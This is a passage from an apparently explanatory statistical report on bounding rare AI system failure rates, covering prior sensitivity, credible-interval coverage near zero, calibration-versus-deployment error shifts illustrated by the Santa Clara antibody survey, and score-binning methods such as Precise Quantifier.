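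The ordinary uniform prior gives the highest upper bound in a much wider class: all priors whose density never rises as the failure rate increases, including those with extra probability at exactly zero. For 1,000 clean conversations, no prior in this class gives a bound above 0.30%. Each is a mixture of uniform distributions that run from zero to some limit *t*. Each of those uniform distributions gives the same posterior curve as the ordinary uniform prior, but cut off at *t*. Lowering *t* removes probability only from the upper end, so the bound is highest when *t* = 100%.

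This is a better argument for the uniform prior than any claim that it represents ignorance. An analyst who thinks smaller failure rates are at least as plausible as larger ones can accept the uniform prior's upper bound without settling on a particular prior. The result doesn't cover priors that peak above zero, such as the full-weight prior from the old version, whose bound was 0.37%. It also doesn't give a useful lower limit, because the class of priors it covers includes some that put nearly all their probability at zero.

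The argument also works with an imperfect classifier, if the prior on prevalence is independent of the priors on the error rates. For the new monitor, the upper bound is highest when the false positive rate is zero, since every flag is then a real failure. With a sensitivity of 85%, the upper bound cannot exceed 0.074%, whatever the prior on the false positive rate.

### What a prior sensitivity report should contain

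Readers need enough information to replace the analyst's priors with their own. A useful report would include:

- **The raw counts.** These are the flags and total cases in deployment, and the results for known failures and known benign cases. With these six numbers, anyone can refit the model.
- **Each prior and its source.** The report should cover the sensitivity and the false positive rate as well as the prevalence. It should say whether the analyst chose the priors before seeing the data, and show how much probability each one gives to each tenfold range of rates.
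- **Results under several priors.** These should include a uniform prior, the analyst's preferred one, and priors that favour very small values of the prevalence and of the false positive rate, changed one at a time. Medians and upper bounds both belong in the table, because they can differ greatly in how much they depend on the prior.
- **The highest upper bound over a stated class of priors.**
- **Any probability placed on exactly zero.** The report should give its size, the distribution used for rates above zero, and the result without it.
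- **The weight given to older data.** Results with full, partial and no weight show whether a low estimate depends on the assumption that nothing has changed.

For the new monitor, such a report could give an upper bound of 0.061% under uniform priors and a highest upper bound of 0.074% over the wider class. It should not lead with a central estimate, because the median ranges from below 0.0001% to about 0.06% across reasonable priors.

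## How often do credible intervals contain the true prevalence when it is near zero?

When the true prevalence is near zero, the share of repeated samples in which a 95% credible interval contains it can be much higher or lower than 95%, depending heavily on whether the analyst reports a central, shortest or one-sided interval.

### Correct on average over the prior

Suppose an analyst evaluates thousands of systems whose true failure rates follow her prior exactly. She collects data on each system and computes a 95% credible interval. Among systems that produce the same data, the true rates follow the posterior, so 95% of them lie inside the interval. This is true for every possible dataset, so 95% of all her intervals contain the true rate. The result holds at any sample size and for all three kinds of interval.

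Gustafson and Greenland (2009), in *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data*, call this average *labwise coverage*, because it is the share of a laboratory's intervals that would contain the true value over a long series of different studies. It does not guarantee coverage at any single true value. For example, a uniform prior gives failure rates below 0.0025% a total probability of 0.0025%, so intervals could miss all of them without noticeably changing the average.

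### A true rate of 1 in 100,000

With 1,000 correctly labelled conversations, no failures and a uniform prior, the central 95% credible interval runs from 0.0025% to 0.37%. If the true rate is 0.001% (1 in 100,000), the whole interval lies above it. Any failures in the sample would raise the lower limit further, so the interval's coverage at that rate is zero.

The one-sided interval runs from zero to 0.30% after a sample with no failures, and it always contains the true rate. The shortest interval is the same after such a sample, because the posterior density is highest at zero. After one failure, the shortest interval starts at about 0.004% and excludes the true rate, but only 1% of samples contain a failure.

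| True failure rate | Central | Shortest | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 90.5% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 92.0% | 98.1% | 100% |
| 1% | 96.4% | 94.5% | 97.1% |

The central interval's coverage jumps from zero to 97.5% as the true rate rises past 0.0025%, the interval's lower limit when the count is zero. A simple fix is to set that limit to zero, which raises the coverage at a true rate of 0.001% to 99% and leaves the other rows unchanged.

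Without the repair, the central interval can fail on average too if the prior is wrong. Suppose the true failure rates of a company's systems follow the Beta(0.1, 1) distribution from the previous section, but the analyst uses a uniform prior. About 35% of the systems have failure rates below 0.0025%, and her central intervals never extend that low, so at most 65% of them can contain the true rate.

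If a system never fails, the central interval excludes the true prevalence of zero in every sample, because its lower limit is always positive. As with the monitor, a positive lower limit is therefore not evidence that failures exist.

### Choosing the interval before seeing the data

Physicists call it "flip-flopping" when someone uses the data to choose between an upper limit and a central interval. Feldman and Cousins, in *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals*, describe a physicist who measures a quantity that cannot be negative, with normally distributed errors. He reports a 90% upper limit if the result is less than three standard errors above zero, and a 90% central interval otherwise. When the true value is two standard errors above zero, the upper limit is below it in 10% of experiments and the central interval is entirely above it in another 5%,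 so the coverage is 85%.

The same thing happens with counts of failures. Suppose an analyst with 1,000 conversations and a uniform prior reports a one-sided 95% interval if she sees fewer than five failures and a central 95% interval otherwise. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, the coverage is 92.8%. Always using either one would give about 96%.

*Another Look at Confidence Intervals* (2014) argues that flip-flopping has a fairly small relative effect. In borderline cases, it raises the rate of wrongly excluding a real signal by up to 50% over the nominal level, for instance from 10% to 15%. It does not affect the average guarantee, because whichever credible interval the analyst picks still has a 95% posterior probability.

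The loss of coverage seems modest, but there is a second reason to choose between the one-sided and central intervals in advance. After a sample of 1,000 with no failures, a company that wants a low number can quote the one-sided bound of 0.30% instead of the central interval's 0.37%, while a critic can quote the central interval's positive lower limit. A one-sided interval directly addresses a claim that failures are rare.

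The shortest interval switches between forms by itself. It starts at zero when the estimate is low and above zero when the estimate is higher. Marchand, Strawderman and colleagues (2008), in *On the frequentist coverage of Bayesian credible intervals for lower bounded means*, calculated what this costs for models such as a normal measurement of a mean that cannot be negative, with a flat prior. For a nominal 95% interval and normal errors, their formulas give:

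- 95.2% coverage when the true mean is exactly zero;
- at least 95% when it is within about 1.15 standard errors of zero;
- a minimum of 92.5% to 92.7%, about 3.3 standard errors above zero;
- a gradual return to 95% beyond that.

At the minimum, the interval can miss on both sides, much like the flip-flopping physicist's.

Marchand and Strawderman (2012), in *On Bayesian credible sets in restricted parameter space problems and lower bounds*, studied other ways to divide the 5% between the two tails. They prove that coverage is always above 90.5% for a class of intervals that put all 5% in the upper tail when the estimate is close to zero. Central intervals are not in this class and have zero coverage when the true mean is zero. They conclude that even for a given problem there may be no "single universal assessment" of how Bayesian intervals perform. Their theorems cover continuous measurements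 and do not carry over directly to counts of rare failures.

### Simulated evaluations of language models

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested normal-approximation, bootstrap, Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Bayesian intervals for a language model's accuracy on small benchmarks, at nominal levels from 80% to 99.5%. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation.) They drew 100 true accuracies from a uniform distribution and simulated 200 datasets for each accuracy at each of four benchmark sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions).

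The Bayesian and Wilson intervals had close to nominal coverage even on the smallest benchmarks. Coverage was well below nominal for the normal-approximation and bootstrap intervals, and even with 100 questions the 95% normal intervals had only 92.5% coverage. Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. In another test, where the questions came in related groups, such as several questions about one passage, only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups had the right coverage at every size.

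The Bayesian intervals' average coverage had to be correct, apart from simulation error, because the analysis used the same uniform prior that had generated the true accuracies. The grouped test also used the same model to generate and analyse the data. The Wilson interval had no such advantage, so its good coverage is more informative.

The design also provides little evidence about failure rates near zero. Out of 100 uniform draws, one on average gives a failure rate below 1%, and there is only about a 10% chance that any gives a rate below 0.1%. Bowyer and colleagues also tested the intervals when the prior was wrong, by generating accuracies from three other beta distributions, with means of 17%, 50% and 83%, and by fixing the accuracy at 50%, 80% or 95%. The Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide but generally did no worse than the normal approximation, although the lowest fixed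 failure rate was 5%.

For a single model, they mainly recommend either a Wilson interval or a central Bayesian one. These perform very differently for a model that fails on one question in 10,000. On a benchmark of 100 questions, the central interval after a perfect score runs from 0.025% to 3.6%, and any failure moves it higher, so it never contains the true failure rate of 0.01%. The Wilson interval starts at zero after a perfect score and contains the true rate 99% of the time.

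### Simulated prevalence surveys with imperfect tests

Flor and colleagues compared intervals for a prevalence measured with an imperfect test. They created 1,000 combinations of prevalence, sensitivity, specificity and sample sizes, and simulated 1,000 datasets from each. Their Bayesian method used uniform priors and reported the shortest 95% interval.

Its coverage was close to 95% across the combinations. A frequentist interval by Lang and Reiczigel did about as well, though its coverage was slightly too high and it tended to be a little longer. Four traditional intervals had coverage well below 95%. Three of them treated the sensitivity and specificity as known exactly, and the fourth used a normal approximation.

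This is stronger evidence than an overall average, because Flor and colleagues calculated the coverage separately for each combination. But they do not break the results down by prevalence. They drew prevalences evenly from 0% to 100%, so on average only ten of 1,000 draws are below 1%, and one is below 0.1%. They also drew false positive rates evenly from 0% to 40%, so a combination like the monitor's, with prevalence and false positive rate both at 0.1% or less, would come up about once in 400,000 draws.

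The Lang-Reiczigel interval is the older method that too often lay entirely above the true prevalence in the simulations by Bayer and colleagues described earlier. Those simulations covered prevalences from 0.5% to 2%, so the interval that had matched the Bayesian one across the full range did worse at low prevalence. It is unclear whether the Bayesian interval would also have done worse there, because neither Bayer and colleagues nor Cai and colleagues included a Bayesian interval.

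For the monitor, the coverage of Bayesian intervals is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Suppose its sensitivity is known to be 85%, its true false positive rate is 0.1%, and it has run on so many conversations that the flag rate is known exactly. The only thing left to chance is how many of the 2,000 benign calibration cases it flags. Uniform priors on the prevalence and the false positive rate then give the following coverage for nominal 95% intervals:

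| True prevalence | Central | Shortest | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 14% | 86% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 86% | 86% | 100% |
| 0.059% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The shortest interval is less reliable here than with perfect labels. It misses the two lower prevalences whenever the calibration set contains no false alarms, which has a probability of 14%. The model then attributes most of the flags to real failures, and the posterior density is highest at the largest possible prevalence. In that case, the shortest interval starts at about 0.017% when the true prevalence is 0.001%. The one-sided interval avoids this error because it includes every prevalence from zero up to its bound.

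At 0.059%, all three intervals contain the true prevalence more often than their nominal level requires. The calibration set has so few false alarms that the data are consistent with a wide range of prevalences, and the true prevalence lies well inside that range.

### Does coverage at a single true value matter?

In *Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?* (2011), D. A. S. Fraser argues that outside a special class of models, a Bayesian interval can contain the true value at a rate "quite different from that claimed". He considers such an interval an unreliable approximation to a confidence interval. Feldman and Cousins likewise call significant undercoverage at any true value "a serious flaw". The true value is fixed but unknown, so good average coverage over hypothetical systems offers little reassurance to someone who cares about one particular system, especially if the analyst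 chose the prior.

The objection is strong for rare failures. If the analyst with 1,000 correctly labelled conversations uses a Beta(0.1, 1) prior and finds no failures, her one-sided upper bound is 0.06%. At a true rate of 0.1%, 37% of samples contain no failures, and each of these gives a bound below the true rate, which makes the system look safer than it is. Coverage is therefore 63%, no better than the Wald interval's.

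Bayesians reply that no one repeats the same study of the same true value forever. Gustafson and Greenland argue that researchers face a series of different problems, so labwise coverage is what matters in practice. Bayarri and Berger trace this argument to Jerzy Neyman, who invented confidence intervals. Gustafson and Greenland add that a good prior makes intervals much shorter. In 500,000 simulated studies of possible causes of disease, most of which had almost no effect, ordinary confidence intervals and Bayesian intervals with the correct prior both had 95% coverage, but the Bayesian intervals were about half as long.

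A wrong prior can reduce coverage slightly or substantially. In the same simulation, the incorrect priors tested gave labwise coverage between 90% and 97%, with the lowest figures coming from priors that were too concentrated. The losses were larger in a survey of 500 people in which some did not respond and the data contained no information about how nonrespondents differed from respondents. The analyst's prior gave equal weight to a range of possible differences. Coverage was 95% when the true difference came from that range, 80% when it came from a range 50% wider, and 71% when it was fixed at one end of the analyst's range. A cautious frequentist interval kept 95% coverage in that last case but was 17% longer.

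Data from earlier studies can correct a poor prior. In another example from Gustafson and Greenland, the true values came from a distribution whose mean the analyst did not know. Coverage was below 80% with her worst initial guess, but it quickly approached 95% as she used more earlier studies to estimate that mean. A company that has evaluated many systems could similarly estimate how their failure rates vary, provided that the next system resembles the earlier ones.

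Singh and Xie (2011), in *Discussion of "Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?"*, call it debatable whether a gap between credibility and coverage should be a concern. For rare failures, the answer should depend on whether the interval falls above or below the true rate. Gustafson and Greenland see little benefit in correct coverage at every true value if a miss does equal harm in every study, but in safety evaluations some misses do more harm than others. If the central interval has a lower limit of 0.0025% when the true rate is 0.001%, the error is embarrassing but mostly harmless. An upper bound of 0.06% when the true rate is 0.1% could lead a company to release a system it should have held back.

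Physicists have made a similar compromise. According to Feldman and Cousins, the Particle Data Group, which publishes standard reference values for particle physics, recommended a uniform prior because it gives cautious intervals by frequentist standards. Feldman and Cousins know of no basis for the recommendation in Bayesian theory. They prefer confidence intervals for publishing results, although they think scientists should make decisions in a Bayesian way.

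An analyst can check a Bayesian method by simulating data at several fixed prevalences, such as 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%, instead of drawing the true values from her prior. She should count the intervals that lie entirely below the truth separately from those entirely above it. She should also generate a new calibration set for each simulation, because for the monitor most of the misses come from the calibration set.

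## What if the classifier's error rates differ between calibration and deployment?

The intervals so far all assume label shift. If the classifier's error rates in deployment differ from those on the calibration set, the analyst corrects for the wrong rates, and a larger sample narrows the interval without removing the bias. The Santa Clara antibody survey of April 2020 is a good example because several teams analysed nearly the same counts and disagreed mostly about this assumption.

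### What the survey reported

A Stanford team led by Eran Bendavid recruited 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, mostly through Facebook advertisements, and tested them for antibodies to the COVID-19 virus. Fifty people, or 1.5%, tested positive. The team weighted the sample to match the county by sex, ethnicity and zip code, which raised the rate to 2.8%. They then corrected for the test's errors, which gave a prevalence of 2.5% using the manufacturer's error rates and 4.2% using error rates from the team's own checks.

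The higher figure came from a very small calibration set. The test had detected 25 of 37 known infections and given no false positives among 30 uninfected people, so the correction meant dividing 2.8% by 0.676. But by the one-sided bound described earlier, zero false positives in 30 people is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 9.5%. A false positive rate of just 1.5% could have produced all 50 positives.

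The team concluded that 48,000 to 81,000 people had been infected, 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. That implied a death rate of 0.12% to 0.2% among the infected, compared with estimates of 0.5% to 1% from places with large outbreaks. In *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, a review of the first report, Johns Hopkins reviewers judged that the data did not support such dramatic under-reporting. Even a modest change in the assumed specificity would alter the result substantially. The reviewers also worried that people had volunteered because they had had symptoms, and that the weights affected the result so much.

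In *Estimating COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, Bennett and Steyvers (2020) fitted the prevalence and both error rates together and obtained lower estimates. According to *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*, the chance that a positive result in the survey was correct could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

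### From one pooled test to a hierarchical model

Gelman and Carpenter started with the basic joint model and, using the first report's calibration data (401 uninfected and 122 infected people), got a shortest 95% interval of 0 to 1.8%. Gelman and Vehtari (2022) reran the same model in *Building up to a hierarchical model* and got 0.11% to 1.86%. The two intervals are almost equally long, so random variation in the simulation probably determined which one came out shorter.

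A second version of the survey report added more calibration data, for a total of 13 studies of specificity and three of sensitivity. The survey team added up the counts as if they came from one large experiment. Gelman and Carpenter objected that a test's error rates can vary between experiments, and that these particular studies were not consistent with a constant rate. They therefore fitted a *hierarchical model*, in which each study *j* has its own false positive rate *f_j* and sensitivity *s_j*, scattered around averages that the model also estimates:

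log(*f_j*/(1 − *f_j*)) ~ Normal(μ_*f*, σ_*f*)

log(*s_j*/(1 − *s_j*)) ~ Normal(μ_*s*, σ_*s*)

The first line is equivalent to the paper's version, which uses specificity. The two σ values measure how much the rates vary between studies on the log-odds scale. If σ is zero, every study has the same rate and the analyst can pool the counts. If σ is very large, the other studies provide almost no information about a new one. The model treats the survey as one more setting, with its own error rates but no controls of its own, so all the information about those rates comes from the other studies and the survey's flag rate.

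The σ values need priors too. Gelman and Carpenter first used a weak prior, the positive half of a normal distribution with a scale of 1. If σ_*s* were 1 and a typical study had a sensitivity of 80%, about two-thirds of studies would have sensitivities between 60% and 92%. They then repeated the analysis with a scale of 0.3.

| 95% interval | Weak priors (scale 1) | Stronger priors (scale 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
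| Prevalence | 0 to 16% | 0.1% to 2.1% |
| Sensitivity in the survey | 6.5% to 100% | 62% to 96% |
| False positive rate in the survey | 0 to 1.3% | 0.1% to 1.3% |

A prevalence of 16% is possible under the weak priors, even though only 1.5% of people tested positive, because the test might have missed nearly every infection. If its sensitivity were 10% and it gave no false positives, 1.5% of people testing positive would mean a prevalence of 15%. The three sensitivity studies caught 78 of 85, 27 of 37 and 25 of 35 infections, all far above 10%, but three studies are too few to estimate how much sensitivity varies between studies. Even if each study had measured its own sensitivity perfectly, a 95% confidence interval for σ_*s* would run from about half to six times their observed standard deviation. With 13 studies, it would run from about 0.7 to 1.7 times.

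Gelman and Carpenter considered such low sensitivities unrealistic, so they made the prior stronger. With σ_*s* at 0.3, a new study would have about a two-thirds chance of a sensitivity between 78% and 87%. This change brought the upper limit for the prevalence down from 16% to 2.1%, while the upper limit for the false positive rate stayed at 1.3%. (Their table gives a median prevalence of 1.6% under both sets of priors. The second figure looks too high, since the median error rates beside it imply about 1.2%.)

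### How much the priors on variation matter

Gelman and Carpenter can be criticised for changing the prior after seeing an answer they did not like. They reply that the first result made them notice something they already knew, that a test's sensitivity should not vary so much. They also point out that pooling is itself an extreme prior, because it sets both σ values to exactly zero. The reply is convincing for the upper limit, because hardly anyone would defend a sensitivity of 6.5%. But the final interval of 0.1% to 2.1% still depends on a judgement about the test that the calibration data could not settle.

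To see how far the judgement mattered, they refitted the model with prior scales from 0.01 to 1 for each σ. The median prevalence hardly changed, but the ends of the interval did:

- **The upper end** depended on the prior for variation in sensitivity. With a scale above about 0.5, the data barely limited it.
- **The lower end** was fairly stable unless the prior forced the false positive rate to be nearly the same in every study. The interval then became too narrow.

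An error in the false positive rate mainly affects the lower end of the credible interval, because that rate determines whether false positives could account for all the observed positives. An error in the sensitivity mainly affects the upper end, because correcting for sensitivity only scales up what remains after the false positives are subtracted.

Gelman and Vehtari added a check that slightly strengthens or weakens one part of the model at a time. In the hierarchical model with weak priors, changing the priors on the average error rates shifted the prevalence estimate about ten times as much as changing the weight of the survey's 50 positives. When they pooled all the controls, the survey data affected the estimate more than the calibration data.

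The stronger prior on σ_*f* is harder to defend than the one on σ_*s*. It gave less than a 2% probability to values above 0.72, yet the posterior median was 0.72, so the prior conflicted strongly with the data from the 13 specificity studies. An earlier analysis, *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (Gelman, 2020), tightened only the prior on sensitivity and left the prior on specificity weak, which gave a central 95% interval of 0.3% to 2.4%. This seems the better compromise because it uses outside judgement only where the data are thin.

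### Why pooling gives a narrower interval

Cai and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the survey, reanalysed it with the exact method described earlier. Their unweighted interval for the prevalence was 0 to 2.06% with 371 negative controls, and 0.68% to 1.87% with all 3,324 controls pooled. Only the second interval excludes zero.

| Treatment of the calibration data | Bayesian 95% interval | Exact 95% interval |
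|---|---|---|
| First report's negative controls (401 or 371) | 0 to 1.8% | 0 to 2.06% |
| All 3,324 negative controls, pooled | 0.7% to 1.9% | 0.68% to 1.87% |
| Error rates vary, weak priors | 0 to 16% | – |
| Error rates vary, stronger priors | 0.1% to 2.1% | – |

The Bayesian figure in the second row comes from Gelman's earlier analysis. The disagreement comes from the assumption that the test had the same false positive rate in all 13 studies and in the survey. It has little to do with Bayesian statistics, since both sides get practically the same interval when they pool the same controls. Gelman and Carpenter cite a non-Bayesian analysis by Will Fithian that also finds the survey no longer rules out a prevalence of zero once the specificity can vary between studies.

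The individual counts, which Gelman and Vehtari list, make the problem plain. Four small studies account for 11 of the 16 false positives:

| Negative controls | People | False positives | Rate | Adjusted count if the survey had this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine studies | 2,983 | 5 | 0.17% | 1.6% |
| Four studies | 341 | 11 | 3.2% | below zero |
| All 13, pooled | 3,324 | 16 | 0.48% | 1.2% |

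Splitting the studies after seeing the results exaggerates the contrast, but chance can't plausibly explain all of it. At the pooled rate of 0.48%, we would expect between one and two false positives in the four small studies and about five in the largest, which had 1,102 people and no false positives. The pooled rate is an average of settings where the test almost never gave false positives and settings where it gave enough to explain every positive in the survey. Adding more controls makes that average more precise but doesn't show which kind of setting the survey was.

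Cai and colleagues argue that the test's true specificity may have been higher than the pooled figure. They think most of the "false positives" were probably real infections, because those controls gave blood during the pandemic and a negative swab test cannot rule out an earlier infection. Most of the others came from patients who are rare in the general population, such as people with extremely high levels of rheumatoid factor (an antibody common in rheumatoid arthritis). Cai and colleagues describe the simple pooling as illustrative. They also tried methods that allow for differences between studies and found their results "reasonably" robust, but they do not report what those methods produced.

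If they are right about the controls, the prevalence was probably nearer 1.6% than 1.2%. But their argument is a reason to relabel or exclude the doubtful controls, not to average them with the rest. It also depends on knowing where each false positive came from, which can't be determined from the totals alone. DiCiccio and colleagues likewise note that the extra controls came from different times and places and that several statisticians had questioned combining them. With the first report's data, their approximate intervals ran from 0 to about 2.1%.

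Outside evidence does not settle the matter. *SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence and neutralizing activity in donor and patient blood* found antibodies in one of 1,000 Bay Area blood donors (0.1%) in early April 2020 and in one of 387 hospital patients (0.26%). These results suggest a low prevalence, but blood donors have to be well and the patients were in hospital for non-respiratory problems, so both groups probably had fewer recent infections than the county as a whole. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) calls the survey inconclusive on statistical grounds, but adds that common sense rules out a prevalence of exactly zero.

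The published paper, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), gives an unweighted prevalence of 1.2% (interval 0.7% to 1.8%) and a weighted prevalence of 2.8% (interval 1.3% to 4.2%). The unweighted interval is nearly the same as the pooled ones and is too narrow for the same reason. The data are compatible with both the survey team's estimate and a prevalence close to zero.

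### When the known failures are the easy ones

The survey's positive controls were patients with confirmed COVID-19. In early 2020, those were mostly people ill enough for a doctor to order a test, whereas the survey was meant to find infections that nobody had noticed. If mild infections produce fewer antibodies, the test would detect fewer of them. Calibration sets for AI systems have a similar weakness if they contain mostly blatant failures.

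Suppose the monitor catches 85% of the 200 known failures but only 40% of the failures in ordinary traffic. The adjusted-count estimate should then be 0.125% instead of 0.059%, and the upper 95% bound about 0.3% instead of 0.144%. The error makes the system look safer than it is. The data don't show the error, because a monitor that misses subtle failures can raise as few flags as one with fewer failures to find.

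The benign cases in the calibration set can also be too easy. Suppose 1% of real conversations are crime fiction, and the monitor flags 5% of those and 0.1% of everything else. Its false positive rate in deployment is then 0.149%, but a calibration set without crime fiction would give an estimate of 0.1%. Deliberately difficult benign cases instead make the false positive rate look too high and the prevalence too low, as the rheumatoid patients may have done in the antibody studies.

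The error rates of judges that grade language models also differ between settings. Fiedler compared two models on biology questions, using one calibration set for both. Google's Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. With one of the judges, the adjusted count put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. That judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and the shared calibration set did not account for the difference. With separate calibration for each model, the interval included the true difference, but it ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

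Fiedler recommends estimating Youden's J (sensitivity minus the false positive rate) for each model and treating a clear difference as a warning. When failures are rare, that check would miss the most dangerous change, a small rise in the monitor's false positive rate. A rise from 0.10% to 0.15% would lower J by only 0.0005. Analysts should compare the false positive rates directly, although they would need about 78,000 labelled benign conversations from each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the 5% significance level.

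### A false positive rate that explains every flag

If the monitor's false positive rate is 0.15% in deployment instead of the 0.10% measured in calibration, false positives alone would account for all 150 of its flags. The difference is one extra false alarm per 2,000 benign conversations.

With 2,000 benign calibration cases, the joint model's interval is wide enough to allow for this possibility. A larger calibration set would remove that protection. Suppose the developers had tested the monitor on 200,000 benign conversations and seen 200 false alarms. The estimated prevalence would still be 0.059%, but the 95% interval would run from about 0.026% to 0.092%. If the false alarm rate in deployment were 0.15%, that whole interval would be wrong. No calculation within the model would reveal the error, because the model accounts for chance in measuring the calibration rate but assumes that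 the deployment rate is the same.

### What a hierarchical model can and cannot repair

A hierarchical model can account for differences in error rates between settings if the analyst has calibration data from several of them, such as different products, languages or months. It prevents one large calibration set from dominating the result, and it uses data from the other settings to improve estimates for those with few labels. For a new setting, it widens the interval according to how much error rates vary across the known settings.

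When failures are rare, even modest variation in the false positive rate matters. A rise from 0.10% to 0.15% is a shift of 0.4 on the log-odds scale. If σ_*f* were 0.3, about one setting in 11 would have a false positive rate at least 1.5 times the typical one. If σ_*f* were 1, about one in three would. Unless a developer can rule out variation of that size, every flag could be a false positive.

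The number of settings limits how well the model can estimate σ, however many cases each setting contains. With a single calibration set, the data contain no information about σ, so its posterior is the same as its prior. Kuh and colleagues could not estimate variation between studies for their Melbourne survey because they had only one dataset for estimating the test's error rates.

The model also can't correct a bias that all the calibration sets share, because it treats deployment as another draw from the same population of settings. If every set contains mainly blatant failures, the estimated sensitivities will be similar, σ_*s* will look small, and the model will give a narrow interval around a sensitivity that is too high. Gelman and Carpenter acknowledge that the model needs further information or assumptions if the current experiment might have unusual measurement properties. Their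 model treats sensitivity and specificity as independent because separate studies had measured them, but a judge that becomes more lenient in deployment would change both.

An analyst who lacks data from enough settings to fit a hierarchical model can still report how far the error rates could shift before the conclusion changes. The estimated prevalence reaches zero when the false positive rate equals the flag rate. For the monitor, this happens if the false positive rate is 1.5 times the one measured in calibration. For the Santa Clara survey, it happens at about three times the pooled false positive rate, and all four of the small studies had rates higher than that.

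## Do classifier scores give narrower intervals than yes-or-no flags?

Most classifiers produce a score, such as a probability of failure between 0 and 1, and flag every case above a threshold. The models described so far use only the flags, so a case that barely crosses the threshold counts the same as one with the highest score. Using the scores usually narrows the interval for the prevalence. For rare failures, though, raising the threshold can achieve much of this gain, and the remaining gain depends on how often benign cases get very high scores, which is hard to measure.

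### What a threshold throws away

Suppose the monitor's developers divide its flags into moderate and very high scores.

| Score | Known failures | Known benign | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 30 | 1,998 | 99,850 |
| Flagged, moderate | 70 | 2 | 120 |
| Flagged, very high | 100 | 0 | 30 |

Suppose also that the true rate of very high scores among benign conversations is 1 in 100,000. If the prevalence is 0.059%, about 30 failures and one benign conversation should get very high scores, and about 21 failures and 99 benign conversations should get moderate ones. Failures would make up 97% of the conversations with very high scores and 17% of those with moderate scores. Yes-or-no flags would show only that about a third of all flagged conversations are failures.

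If the developers knew all these rates exactly, using the three score bins instead of the flags would reduce the standard error of the prevalence estimate from 0.0144% to 0.0104%. But they could get most of that gain by raising the threshold so that the monitor flags only very high scores, which would reduce the standard error to 0.0110%. The original threshold was too low for such rare failures.

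In practice, analysts have to estimate the rates from the calibration set. With uniform priors, the three bins lower the 95% upper bound on prevalence from 0.144% to about 0.07%, and the median from about 0.07% to 0.036%. The upper bound falls because about half of all failures should score very high and only 30 conversations did, so there can't be many more than 60 failures unless, by chance, fewer of them than expected scored very high. Raising the threshold for a yes-or-no flag gives almost exactly the same posterior here, but with bins the analyst doesn't have to guess the best threshold in advance and isn't tempted to choose it after seeing the results.

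### Precise Quantifier

Igiraneza and colleagues call their Bayesian method for binned scores *Precise Quantifier*. It works as follows:

1. Divide the range of scores into bins.
2. Let *a_k* be the probability that a failure scores in bin *k*, and *b_k* the same probability for a benign case. Each set of probabilities gets a Dirichlet prior, which extends the beta distribution to more than two categories.
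3. Give the prevalence π a uniform prior. Under label shift, an unlabelled case falls in bin *k* with probability π*a_k* + (1 − π)*b_k*.
4. Combine the priors with the bin counts for known failures, known benign cases and unlabelled cases.
5. Use the posterior to predict the share of failures in the unlabelled sample.

If bin *k* contains *u_k* known failures, *v_k* known benign cases and *x_k* unlabelled cases, it contributes this factor to the likelihood:

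*a_k*^*u_k* × *b_k*^*v_k* × (π*a_k* + (1 − π)*b_k*)^*x_k*

With two bins, this is BayesianCC, the joint model for flags.

The last step makes the result a *prediction interval*, meaning an interval for the share of failures in the sample rather than the rate in the population. If reviewers label 1,000 conversations correctly and find no failures, the sample's share is zero, but the population's rate could still be as high as 0.30%. A company needs the sample's share to know how many failures occurred last month, and the population rate to make claims about future conversations.

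The distinction between confidence and prediction intervals may matter little when a classifier assigns the labels. *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* (Tasche, 2019) tested both on samples of 50 and found that ordinary confidence intervals usually contained the sample's true share often enough. The prediction intervals were often too wide because Tasche simulated the number of positive cases independently of the sample. Precise Quantifier's model doesn't need this independent simulation, since the bin counts are evidence about which cases in the sample are failures.

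### What the tests of Precise Quantifier found

In the first version of their paper, Igiraneza and colleagues used calibration sets of 100 or 1,000 cases, half of them positive, and reported 50% intervals. They tested simulated scores and three collections of online reviews. The table gives average interval widths for the simulated scores. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

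| AUC | Labelled cases | Unlabelled cases | Average width of 50% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 100 | 100 | 17 points |
| 0.76 | 1,000 | 100 | 13 points |
| 0.76 | 1,000 | 500 | 7 points |
| 0.76 | 1,000 | More than 500 | 5 points |
| 0.96 | 1,000 | 100 | 5 points |

Precise Quantifier gave the narrowest intervals among the methods with adequate coverage. BayesianCC usually gave the second narrowest, although a bootstrapped method that also uses binned scores sometimes gave equal or slightly narrower intervals than BayesianCC when the classifier was accurate. Bootstrapped expectation maximisation, explained below, sometimes gave narrower intervals than Precise Quantifier, but its coverage could fall below 50% and decreased as the unlabelled sample grew.

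A 50% interval is a weak test for safety purposes because it gives little information about the tail of the posterior that determines an upper bound. A 95% interval would be almost three times as wide if the posterior were roughly normal. The October 2026 version of the paper uses 90% intervals instead. It also uses eight bins with roughly equal numbers of cases, whereas the first version used four bins by default. Eight bins gave slightly narrower intervals than four. Using more than eight didn't narrow them further, and 16 or 32 bins could reduce coverage when the classifier was weaker or stronger than the default.

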